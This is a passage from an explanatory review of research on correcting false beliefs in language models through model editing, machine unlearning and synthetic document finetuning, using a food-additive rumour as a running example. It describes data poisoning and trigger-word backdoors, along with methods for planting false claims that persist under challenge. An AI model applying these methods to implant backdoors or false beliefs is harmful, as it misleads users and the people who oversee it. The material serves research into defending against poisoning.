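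A third possibility is that the model simulates the many authors of its training text. An edit might then change what one simulated author says but not what the others say. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its imitation of inconsistent authors.

Hase and colleagues also point out that almost all editing tests turn true answers into false ones. Earlier work found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes, so high scores on these tests may overstate how well the same methods would correct a rumour.

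### A test against an exact reasoner

To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues built a dataset for which they could calculate the right response to every edit. They drew 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people, places and things. Some properties made others more likely; for instance, where a person studied affected their probable occupation.

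They trained a language model of 83 million weights on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model starts by treating every possible answer as equally likely and then counts. If n(o) is the number of times the data gives answer o for a subject and relation, its probability for o is

(1 + n(o)) / Σ (1 + n(o′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers o′. For a property that depends on another, it averages over the possibilities. Suppose that after an edit it gives a person a 95% chance of having attended a university where 60% of graduates become politicians, and a 5% chance of having attended one where 10% do. The probability that this person is a politician is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%.

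Each of the 5,000 test cases included a new fact with a stated weight of evidence. The researchers edited the language model by LoRA finetuning and compared its answers with those of the Bayesian model. The edited model gave the requested answer every time, and its answers about other subjects hardly changed.

The failure appeared in cases where the edit should also have changed a related fact about the same person. The language model agreed with the Bayesian model on 97% of those related facts before editing and on 1% afterwards. The average gap between the two models' probabilities for these facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. In one case, the researchers changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not update her occupation. It also still did not treat the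 statement that she had studied there as true.

This 2024 result came from one editing method on a tiny model, which handled "and", "or" and "not" badly even before the edits. Hase and colleagues acknowledged that a larger model might do better.

Later, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found related failures when it tested nine editing methods on larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. On the 8-billion-weight model and a standard dataset, the methods produced the new answer 96% to 98% of the time. But when the prompt ended in "is not", the edited models still gave the new answer 67% to 77% of the time. On another of the four datasets, the rate was only 4% to 8%, so the weakness varies more than the paper's overall conclusion suggests.

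Liu and colleagues also edited the larger model with denials, such as that her mother tongue "is not English". On the standard dataset, the edited models still gave the denied answer to the ordinary question 76% to 86% of the time. This could be a serious problem for correcting the claim about the additive, since the obvious correction is a denial. An edit stating that the additive does not cause kidney disease might strengthen the association between the two. The researchers also asked the 7-billion-weight model whether the edited statements were true or false. Its accuracy on the standard dataset was only 27% to 37%, although the same edits had succeeded 65% to 94% of the time by the usual measure.

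*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) proposes that edits made with two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT, make the model pay excessive attention to the edited material. This keeps the original fact from surfacing but leaves it encoded. In terms of the Levi identity, these methods add the new claim without first contracting the old one. Ordinary finetuning does not seem to carry a change through to related facts either. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports that every model finetuned on a changed fact scored very low on related facts.

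A developer could also supply new evidence in the prompt instead of changing the weights. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models' answers after receiving evidence this way with exact Bayesian answers. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, but the models failed to update accurately without step-by-step reasoning.

### Whether a model has beliefs to correct

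All of this assumes that the word "belief" usefully describes something in a language model. Some philosophers hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as a rational believer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether such predictions work, but they did not claim to settle the philosophical question.

Researchers presented models with uncertain cases, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50%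 for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable and sometimes decided differently when the same choice was framed as a bet.

This gives a developer some reason to speak of correcting a capable model's belief, at least about yes-or-no questions. But a change to the weights may not fix the belief in every conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write, so a corrected model could still reason its way back to the rumour in some conversations.

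Models may also lack the firm commitments that make human beliefs stable. Sokol and colleagues pressed two groups of eight models, available in October 2025 and February 2026, to abandon claims such as that the Earth is round. They appealed to friendship, for example, or asked how a model could know anything it had not checked, but offered no new evidence. They found conversations in which models gave up each of the five claims tested or suspended judgment, although some of the newer models held out longer. Because they searched for such conversations, the result does not show how often ordinary ones would end that way.

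### Who decides what is correct

Correcting a model's beliefs requires a standard of truth, and that standard needs a source. When the goal is to forget facts, a list of records to remove is enough to work from. Someone has to decide whether each removal request is valid, but not whether the record is true. For example, a singer may want her address removed because it is accurate.

Standard AGM revision accepts every new claim, but logicians have developed versions in which the agent can refuse. In one, the agent accepts a conflicting claim only if it has more value as knowledge than the beliefs it would displace. In another, a core of beliefs can never be revised. In a third, the agent accepts only part of the claim. These versions are more realistic, but someone still has to rank the beliefs or choose the core.

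Experts can't always determine what a corrected model should believe. Hase and colleagues imagine telling a model that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. This should change its estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous, but specialists could reasonably disagree about how much. If half of them said 10% and half said 90%, the average of 50% would be an opinion that none of them held. Other claims are too vague to correct. One editing dataset labels "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true, but whether it is true depends on whether holidays count as expenses and how much money a person may have left over. Hase and colleagues think a model should respond that the claim can't be judged as it stands.

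The additive case is easy because we assume the additive is harmless. Suppose one country's food agency approves it and another restricts it. The agencies might agree about the trials but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A developer could then correct the causal claim and leave the advice to the user, since the advice depends partly on values. If the agencies disagree about the evidence, the best target may be a model that describes the disagreement and gives each side its proper weight. Somebody must still decide which disagreements are genuine, because people who spread the rumour would also say that the evidence is disputed.

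Following the official view is a reasonable default, but official views change. Regulators approved Vioxx, the painkiller mentioned earlier, and its maker later withdrew it. A developer who had trained a model before the withdrawal to dismiss warnings about the drug's effect on the heart would have taught it a falsehood with official support. A correction should therefore come with a source and a date, so that someone can find and reverse it if the evidence changes.

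## Removing bad data, and whether the truth comes back

Once a developer has decided that the additive is harmless, the easiest way to correct the model would be to remove the pages that spread the rumour and rely on the rest of the training data to supply the truth. Nobody would have to write a replacement. This works only if the method can also undo the effect of pages nobody has found, and if the model has learned something true about the additive from the remaining data.

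### The listed pages and everything like them

Triantafillou and colleagues base their distinction between record erasure and concept removal on the difference between training and learning. Training lowers a model's loss on a fixed set of examples, while learning improves its predictions on examples it has never seen. Record erasure undoes the training on the forget set, whereas concept removal has to generalise, as learning does, to examples outside that set.

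Let C be all the training examples that express a concept or behaviour, and let the forget set F be some or all of C. A method achieves concept removal if, given F, the training set D and the trained model, it returns a model that a tester could not distinguish from Train(D \ C), a model trained on D without C. Record erasure takes the same inputs but uses Train(D \ F) as the reference. The definition does not specify how to measure the match, and the (ε, δ) inequality would work for either goal.

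Suppose a training set contains many circles and only a few stars, and the forget set contains two of the circles and one of the stars. After record erasure, the model still recognises the two circles, because it can learn about circles from the remaining ones, but it gets the star wrong. After removal of the whole concept "circle or star", it should do no better on any circle or star than a model trained without either.

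The two goals are the same when F contains all of C. For example, erasing the choir's page and removing everything the model learned about the singer's address are the same task if the address appears only on that page, but different tasks if two other websites also list it.

The gap is widest for things the model learned from many similar examples. Erasing one record from a model trained with differential privacy requires no change. But the same model may have learned a subject from thousands of records, and removing that subject would change it a great deal. A developer who supplies one example as the forget set could therefore be requesting no change or a major one, depending on whether the goal is to remove the record or the subject. The two goals also need different tests, because a membership inference test might find no trace of the forget set in a model that can still answer questions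 about the subject using what it learned from other pages.

Some critics think the distinction already exists in the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that these terms could describe either a method's input or its result. A developer might give a method ten pages and find that nothing changed, that only those pages lost their influence, or that a whole subject disappeared. Any of these might be called data unlearning. The developer can specify the intended result by naming a reference model. Other critics say that researchers need only state their own problem clearly in each paper. The reply is that shared terms would help researchers compare results and choose suitable tests. This reply seems weaker, because once a paper states its reference model, readers know what they need to know, whatever the task is called.

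A harder problem is that usually no one can list C, and F alone does not determine it. A hundred rumour pages from parenting forums could represent one claim about one additive, or a general distrust of additives. The definition is also unclear for broad abilities that a model learns from almost all its data, such as detecting edges in pictures.

For the additive, someone also has to decide whether pages that refute the rumour belong to C. If the concept is the alleged link with kidney disease, they do, and the reference model will have been trained on neither the rumour nor its refutations. If the concept is the assertion that the link exists, the refutations stay in the training data, as belief correction requires. When Triantafillou and colleagues discuss model editing, they mention another possible reference, a model trained on the correct facts from the start. They don't develop the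 idea, but it comes closer to what a worried parent needs than either of their own definitions.

### A thousand pages, a hundred found

Suppose 1,000 pages in the training data falsely claim that the additive causes kidney disease, 250 pages correctly deny it, and the developer has found 100 of the false pages. Suppose also that the model's probability of giving the false answer equals the false pages' share of all pages on the question. Real models do not simply count pages, but the arithmetic shows what the two references involve.

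| False pages removed before retraining | False pages left | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 100 | 900 | 78% |
| 500 | 500 | 67% |
| 750 | 250 | 50% |
| 900 | 100 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Retraining without the 100 pages lowers the probability by about two percentage points. The retrained model is the reference for record erasure, so a method that matched it would have succeeded completely, but most users would still get the answer that the additive is dangerous. A faster or more exact erasure method would not help, because the reference model is wrong too. If the model always outputs its more probable answer, users will see no improvement until the developer has found more than 750 pages.

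After retraining without all 1,000 false pages, the model's answer depends on the 250 correct ones. If there were no correct pages, the calculation would be zero divided by zero, and the retrained model would have to guess, perhaps from training data on similar additives. The share of false pages would also stay at 100% until the developer removed the last one, so removing only 990 would achieve nothing. The recipes that leave out the additive would also remain, so the meal plans might not change.

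### Corrupted images, some of them found

Researchers use the term partial discovery for cases where a developer has found only some of the bad data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested this on image classifiers in 2024, using two measures. Corrected accuracy is the share of right answers on the kind of input that the bad data affects, and retain accuracy is the share of right answers on everything else. A good method should raise corrected accuracy without lowering retain accuracy, even when the developer has found only a small fraction of the bad data. Privacy requests are different because the data is usually accurate and removing it tends to make the model worse.

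The researchers used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and PCam, a set of lymph-node scans labelled for cancer. They corrupted the photographs in two ways. In the poisoning test, they put a small white patch in the bottom right corner of 1% of the training images and gave those images the same class label. A model trained on this data assigns almost any picture with the patch to that class. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels on half the images in each of two similar classes, cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100.

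They then ran each unlearning method with 10% of the corrupted images identified, then 20%, and so on up to all of them. When all the corrupted images were known, retraining from scratch without them gave the best results. In the confusion test, the results of retraining improved steadily as the known share grew. In the poisoning test, retraining brought no improvement until the developer knew about at least 80% of the poisoned images, and even 80% did not remove the effect.

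On CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training data means poisoning 500 images, so finding 80% of them leaves 100. No clean image carries the white patch, so nothing in the remaining data contradicts those 100. Methods that continue training on the remaining data have the same weakness as full retraining, since they also train on the poisoned images that were missed.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), avoided this. It estimates how strongly each weight affects the loss on the forget set and on the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that have a disproportionate effect on the forget set loss, without further training. Given only 10% of the poisoned images, SSD restored the model's accuracy on pictures with the patch. But it also lowered retain accuracy by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

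In the confusion test, SSD did not improve on the untreated model. The researchers found a likely reason in the weights. After poisoning, a few weights mattered hundreds of times more to the forget set than to the other data, up to 800 times, while after the label swaps no ratio reached 200. A model's link between a white patch and one class can depend on a handful of weights, but a blurred boundary between cats and dogs seems to be spread over many. A rumour that affects a model's advice about meals, shopping and health may be more like the blurred boundary, though experiments on photographs can't settle that.

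These experiments also assumed that the corrupted images that were found were a random sample of all the corrupted images. Someone searching for the additive rumour would probably find the pages that state it most plainly and miss those that only hint at it.

Later methods improved on these results. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) adapted SSD so that errors in estimating a weight's importance did less harm. Averaged over the paper's poisoning tests, the new method restored the correct class for 93.7% of the poisoned data, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining, and it cut the average loss of general accuracy from 5.7% to 1.4%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also reports successful corrective unlearning with 10% of the corrupted data identified.

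A developer could also prompt the model instead of searching for pages. *Confess What You Know* (2026) builds the forget set from what the model can generate about a person or thing, without access to the original data. The forget set can then include a belief even when its source pages are missing. So far, though, the method covers only facts that fit the subject, relation and object format, which would exclude a model's distrust of synthetic ingredients.

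### Patterns and one-off errors

Which methods fail depends partly on how much of the bad data someone has found. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, add a second factor, regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Random wrong labels have low regularity, swapped cat and dog labels are in the middle, and a white patch that always produces the same label has high regularity.

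Regularity determines how far the effect of undiscovered bad examples can spread. Retraining on an image of a ship accidentally labeled "frog" teaches the model little except to get that image wrong, but a few patched images teach it a rule that it applies to every patched image later. Retraining with some bad data left in therefore fails more suddenly as regularity rises.

Existing methods tended to suit one part of this range. Potion looks for a small group of responsible weights, which works for a patch but does severe damage when the errors are unrelated and scattered. Example-tied dropout gives each training example its own small set of neurons, alongside neurons shared by all examples, and switches off the example-specific neurons after training. This removes one-off errors, but a pattern found in many examples is stored in the shared neurons and remains.

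The method that Schoepf and colleagues propose, REM, accepts that further training will bring some of the corruption back and tries to control where it goes. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Add new, randomly set neurons to the trained model.
2. Use NPO on the forget set to remove the known corruption from the original part.
3. Train on all the data again to repair the damage, while sending every known corrupted example through the same path in the new neurons. This makes that path the easiest place for the model to store the corruption.
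4. Delete the new neurons.

They tested methods on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images, at all three regularity levels and with 10% to 100% of the corrupted images found. The averages for a small classifier were as follows.

| Method | Corrupted images given their true class | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining without the found images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
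| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

When only some of the bad data has been found, then, a method can produce a better model than the one record erasure aims for. REM succeeds here because it changes the model's behaviour on images still in the retain set, and that same change would make it fail as record erasure.

The singer's address is like a one-off error, because leaving one unrelated page in the data does not bring it back. The additive rumour has high regularity. Its pages differ in style but all make the same claim, which a model can apply to foods none of them mention. These results come from small image classifiers, so they support only the general expectation that a few missed pages do more harm when they repeat a pattern.

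### When every bad example is known

Unlearning can fail even when all the bad data has been found. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods the complete set of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training, and none removed every kind of poison. They tested the methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they had finetuned to judge whether film reviews were positive, and on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

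Some poisons made the model misclassify particular pictures, or give a chosen answer whenever a review contained a trigger word such as "Disney". Others lowered overall accuracy. A new kind added faint random noise to the training inputs. It did almost no harm, but gave the researchers a sensitive way to check whether any influence remained.

For that check, they keep a record of the noise ξ they added to each example, which has standard deviation s. After unlearning, they take the clean version of the example and compute g, the direction in which changing the input would raise the model's loss fastest. They then calculate

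I = (g · ξ) / (s‖g‖).

If the model never trained on the noise, the statistic I averages zero over many examples, with a standard deviation of one. Training on the noise pushes the average above zero. The noise test showed that most of the methods had not fully removed the examples' influence, even though they appeared to have worked by an ordinary membership inference test.

Continued training on clean data worked better for correcting a model's answers than for erasing the influence of bad data, though these results come from separate experiments. In one, poison designed to lower general accuracy reduced the image classifier's accuracy from about 89%, the level a clean retrained model reached, to 69.6%. Continued training on the clean data brought it back to 86.7%. In the other, the same procedure typically failed to remove the traces of the random noise, which had done hardly any damage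 to the model's answers.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures, which they checked on much simpler models. First, poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing the change takes more steps than the methods were allowed. Second, this movement is nearly at right angles to the direction in which clean data pushes the weights, so training on more clean data does little to reverse it. If so, a successful method would have to use the poisoned examples themselves. The eight methods tested did not include NPO, which does use them, and the models tested were small, so the result is more a warning about the older methods than evidence of a limit on what is possible.

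### Restoring facts the model once knew

*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a more modern language model that had learned falsehoods could return to the truth if it received only the false documents and an instruction to unlearn them.

The researchers collected 1,051 facts about 50 people from Wikidata, such as each person's occupation, birthplace and languages. The starting model, with 8 billion weights, answered 65.8% of the questions correctly. They then replaced true values with plausible false ones and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one person. One passage describes Aaron Burr, the American politician, as a Stanford graduate who plays for the Miami Heat basketball team. Each falsehood appeared about 60 times.

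Some versions of the passages also contained true facts about unrelated things, such as the architect of the Sydney Opera House. These versions had k true facts for each falsehood, with k ranging from 0 to 5 across all versions. The researchers trained the model on each version with LoRA, then applied three unlearning methods to the same passages. The retain set was general web text with nothing about the 50 people. Gradient ascent and NPO worked as described earlier. The KL method here pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from those of the corrupted model.

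| k | After corruption | After gradient ascent | After KL | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 49.3% | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 1 | 50.7% | 42.2% | 45.2% | 64.9% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 32.7% | 41.8% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 34.9% | 47.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 35.3% | 42.0% | 63.4% |
| 5 | 44.5% | 38.0% | 44.7% | 63.9% |

NPO brought the model back to within about three percentage points of its original accuracy in every case, although nobody had shown it any correct facts about these people. Gradient ascent always made the model less accurate than it was after the corruption. Surprisingly, surrounding the falsehoods with unrelated truths made them more damaging. The passages that contained only falsehoods were short and repetitive, and the model learned less from them.

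The accuracy figures don't show how the methods differ. At k = 4, Rezaei and colleagues looked at the questions that the original model had answered correctly and the corrupted model got wrong. NPO restored the right answer to 73% of them. Gradient ascent restored 21%, left 12% unchanged, and produced a new wrong answer to the other 66%. A test that checked only whether the planted falsehood was gone would have rated the methods almost equally, with 88% for gradient ascent and 94% for NPO. Gradient ascent also spoiled 32% of the answers that the corruption had left intact, compared with 4% for NPO.

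The choice of forget set also mattered. When the researchers removed the unrelated truths from the passages used for unlearning, KL's result at k = 4 rose from 42.0% to 57.7% and gradient ascent's rose from 35.3% to 47.5%, while NPO's fell slightly, to 60.5%. With some methods, then, a developer would do better to unlearn only the false sentences about the additive than to unlearn whole web pages.

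Other results in the same study weaken the contrast between the methods. With a second set of false passages, written from different prompts, accuracy at k = 4 rose from 39.8% to 53.3% with gradient ascent, 57.0% with KL and 62.1% with NPO. NPO still did best, but the other methods can evidently restore some knowledge. On a different model, with 7 billion weights, NPO recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to corruption, which had fallen from 52.0% to 35.0% and rose back to only 42.5%.

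Unlearning also failed completely in one test. The researchers took 3,107 passages from Wikipedia and replaced common names with those of five people from their list, so that statements about various Johns and Georges became statements about the musician Quincy Jones. Accuracy on the five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%. After unlearning, it was 32.4% with gradient ascent, 28.4% with KL and 31.2% with NPO. This test seems closer to how misinformation appears in web training data than the same short list of errors repeated 60 times, because the false statements are of every kind and scattered through otherwise ordinary text.

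The main experiment favoured recovery in other ways too. The falsehoods came last in training, and the order of training can affect what unlearning does. The developer had every false passage. Corruption and unlearning used the same LoRA configuration, so the unlearning could act on the weights that held the damage.

The false passages may not have replaced the model's knowledge. In a separate test, the researchers planted falsehoods about only 25 of the people. Accuracy fell by 17.7 percentage points on those 25 and by 14.7 points on the 25 whom the passages never mentioned. The model seems to have learned mainly to answer certain kinds of question wrongly, whoever they were about. If so, the true facts were still in the weights, and NPO had to undo this tendency to answer wrongly. The tests also used short factual questions, and a model that answers these correctly again may still get decisions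 that depend on the same facts wrong.

### When the model never knew the truth

All three methods lower the probability of the wrong answer without supplying a right one. The squeezing effect moves the lost probability to the other answers, mostly to those that were already most likely.

Suppose a corrupted model gives a planted falsehood a probability of 80%, the truth 14%, and all other answers a total of 6%. If unlearning removes the falsehood and the other answers keep their proportions, the truth rises to 14/20, or 70%. Now suppose the model learned the falsehood without ever learning the truth. The remaining 20% might be spread evenly over 20 answers, one of which is right. Removing the falsehood raises each of them from 1% to 5%, and the model makes something up. The squeezing effect is useful when the likeliest alternative is the truth, but unwelcome when it is a paraphrase of the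 secret, as it was for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language.

The *RESTOR* results fit this account. NPO usually restored the kinds of facts that the original model knew well, such as people's citizenship and the languages they spoke. It mostly failed on causes of death and awards, which the original model knew less reliably. For those, forgetting the falsehood more often led to another wrong answer. Rezaei and colleagues found the same relationship with all three methods.

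Questions with only two possible answers are an exception. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* used lymph-node scans that either show cancer or do not. The SCRUB method, which moves the model away from the labels in the forget set, did well on these scans even when the developer had found little of the poisoned data. With two labels, moving away from one means moving towards the other. SCRUB did much worse on photographs with 10 or 100 possible labels. So removal might be enough to change the model's answer to "does the additive cause kidney disease?" from yes to no. But it could not supply the reason people who eat more of the additive have more kidney disease, because that question has many possible answers and the model may never have been trained on the right one.

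A developer therefore needs to know whether the model ever learned the truth. If it learned the rumour late, for example during finetuning, a copy saved before that stage would show what it used to output, and the developer could go back to that copy. If the rumour was on the web for decades, no such copy exists, because the model would have been trained on the rumour throughout, mixed with whatever refutations existed. If there were many refutations, removing the rumour might be enough for the model to give the correct answer, as in the last row of the page-counting example. If there were few or none, someone has to supply the truth through editing or corrective documents. Rezaei and colleagues consider it an advantage that their approach needs no correct facts, which can be impractical to collect, but this advantage disappears if the model has no correct knowledge to recover.

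Teaching a model the truth does not remove the need to unlearn false data. *OFFSIDE* tested this by teaching correct facts to a 7-billion-weight model that had learned rumours, either directly or after unlearning. The model learned the correct facts about equally well either way, with a factuality score of 9.26 when taught directly and between 9.19 and 9.23 after any of five unlearning methods. Its rumour score, where lower is better, was 8.36 after direct teaching. Applying a KL method first lowered that score to 4.55, but with the other four methods it was between 7.87 and 8.49. Most of these models could still produce the rumours even though they had learned the correct facts.

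## Whether a correction reaches reasoning and decisions

A developer who has taught the model that the additive is harmless will probably check by asking whether it causes kidney disease. A "no" is weak evidence that the model's understanding has changed, because the model may have learned a new reply to that question and still leave foods containing the additive out of its meal plans, or go back to the rumour when a user insists. To find out, a tester has to set tasks that never mention the claim, and needs some idea of how a model that had always known the truth would do on them.

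### How firmly a planted claim holds

Slocum and colleagues proposed measuring belief depth, the extent to which a model uses a claim in related reasoning, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents its other knowledge. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fell into four classes according to what the model already knew.

| Class | Example of a planted falsehood | What the model knows against it |
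|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical facts |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics |

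The researchers compared synthetic document finetuning with prompting and model editing, which both take less compute. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive hidden prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the best one. For model editing, they broke each claim's background story into single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit.

One planted claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model used it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous responses. Prompting and synthetic documents both got the model to use the planted claims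 in these tasks. Model editing mostly failed, often changing only one consequence of a claim.

Prompting held up much worse than finetuning on synthetic documents when the researchers challenged the planted claim. They told the model that someone had just finetuned it on a falsehood, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Finetuned models mostly kept it, except for some egregious claims, and sometimes used details from the synthetic documents to try to persuade the opposing model. Extra reasoning made little difference to planted claims. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering, and changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

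Different tests sometimes gave conflicting results for the same model. The model finetuned on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Linear probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most planted claims as true and the original facts as false. They did the same for prompted models, which then dropped the claims under pressure, so this kind of probe result alone is poor evidence of firm belief.

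For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter model and trained probes to separate true claims from false ones, including the planted claims. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods. Among the claims planted with documents, however, they missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers add that detecting a planted claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be picking up on a quirk of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

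For a developer correcting a rumour, the most important result is that more varied training documents greatly increased the model's use of a claim in related reasoning, but made little difference to its answers to direct questions. Slocum and colleagues found this by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. A developer who trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of one fact sheet about the additive could therefore get a perfect score on the direct question and see little change in the meal plans.

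All of these experiments replaced a truth with a falsehood or filled a gap in the model's knowledge. They show that finetuning can displace existing beliefs, because in three of the four classes the planted claim had to overcome contrary knowledge. The method doesn't require the new claim to be false. But planting worked better when the original model already gave the false answer a higher probability, which predicted the outcome fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. If the opposite claim has been repeated for decades, "the additive is harmless" might be as implausible to the model as the egregious claims, and just as hard to plant. The experiments also don't show whether the old belief is gone or merely outweighed.

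*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* sought similar depth without a separate training run for every claim. The researchers finetuned one 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in a marked field of the prompt before each document. They then put an unseen claim in that field. They counted a response as belief only if it acted on the claim and never cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The claims held up less well under push-back than in models finetuned on a single claim.

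The strict count mattered because a 27-billion-weight model trained the same way acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of responses. In most of the responses that looked like belief, the model was following the marked field. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the 8-billion-weight model for acting on the claim without citing the prompt. The measured belief rate rose, but they warn that rewarding a model for nearly the same thing they were measuring makes the measure harder to trust. A developer who trains on questions like those in the final test will have the same problem.

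They also found that models trained with ordinary synthetic document finetuning on one false claim lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. They did not test whether documents that teach a true claim have the same effect.

### A guessing game about capitals

Belief-depth tests rely on a judge to decide which claim a long response fits. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) avoided using a judge by applying a fixed rule to turn a model's answers into a decision, so the decision could change only if the answers changed.

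They further trained finished models on short sentences about countries. For certain target countries, they added 1,000 sentences each giving a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained a control model with the same number of sentences in the same positions, but with the true capitals. Neither model was trained on the game.

The game uses a board of eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. Without ever showing the model the whole board, a program asks it seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", naming a different four each time. Each card has its own pattern of seven answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer cannot change the pick.

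Suppose the board contains Paris and Berlin, which have the same answers to three of the seven questions and different answers to the other four. If a model answers all seven as if the capital were Berlin, the program picks the Berlin card. If the model gets the three shared questions right but answers two of the other four for Paris and two for Berlin, its answers are equally close to Paris, Berlin and one other card, and the program breaks the tie using the model's confidence in each answer. A model that has only half learned a falsehood can therefore end up with a card that looks unrelated to it, such as Rome.

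The results for eight models, averaged over five training runs each, were as follows. The arrows run from truthful training to false training.

| Model (billions of weights) | False capital preferred on direct questions, after false training | False capital chosen in the game | True capital chosen in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
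| Qwen2.5 (3) | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear (48) | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

When asked directly, the models gave the false capital almost every time. In the game, they gave it 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than before. Accuracy often fell by more than this increase. Gemma's accuracy, for example, fell by 26.4 points, and the false capital accounts for 10.3 of them.

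The direct test made it easy for a model to prefer the false capital, because it only compared the probabilities of two named cities in sentences much like the training sentences. The game used a different kind of question. The number of options does not explain the gap between the two results, since the smallest model still preferred the false capital 94.5% of the time when it had to choose directly among eight cities.

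If 1,000 false sentences can change nearly all of a model's direct answers but few of its decisions, a correction made with 1,000 true sentences in the same style might be just as limited. The model's answers to the developer would then describe the additive as harmless, but its meal plans for users would be the same as before the correction.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a model still prefers the true answer but its decisions change. With 500 false sentences per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a test that recorded only the preferred answer would have passed those countries. Yet those countries account for 26 of the 63 decisions that moved from the true card to the false one in the smallest model, and 12 of 18 in the next. By comparison, two truthfully trained models differed from each other in this way on only about 3 and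 1.5 boards, respectively. In the smallest model, the average preference for the truth on those countries had shrunk from odds of about 100 million to one per token to about 1.2 to one.

Part of the gap may arise because a model can often reach an answer without using the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu asked a 1.5-billion-weight model, altered to treat Berlin as Chile's capital, which currency is used in Chile's capital. When the model gave only the answer, it named the Chilean peso. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 questions of this kind, the answer fitted the false capital 63 times when the model named the capital first and once when it answered directly. A model that learned to plan meals from recipes without the additive might likewise keep leaving it out until it reasoned explicitly about the ingredient.

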